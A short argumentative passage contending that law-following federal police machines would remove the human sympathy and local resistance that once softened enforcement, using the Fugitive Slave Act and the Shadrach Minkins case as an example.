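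Federal police machines would not preserve local refusal even if they always followed the law. Minnesota's lawyer admitted he would have a much weaker case against well-behaved agents, and law-following machines would behave like those agents. The government could also afford many more machines than agents. The machines would lack the sympathies that led some northern officials and jurors to go easy on people who had escaped slavery or helped others escape. Under the Fugitive Slave Act, a machine that followed federal law would have kept Shadrach Minkins in custody and sent him back to Virginia.
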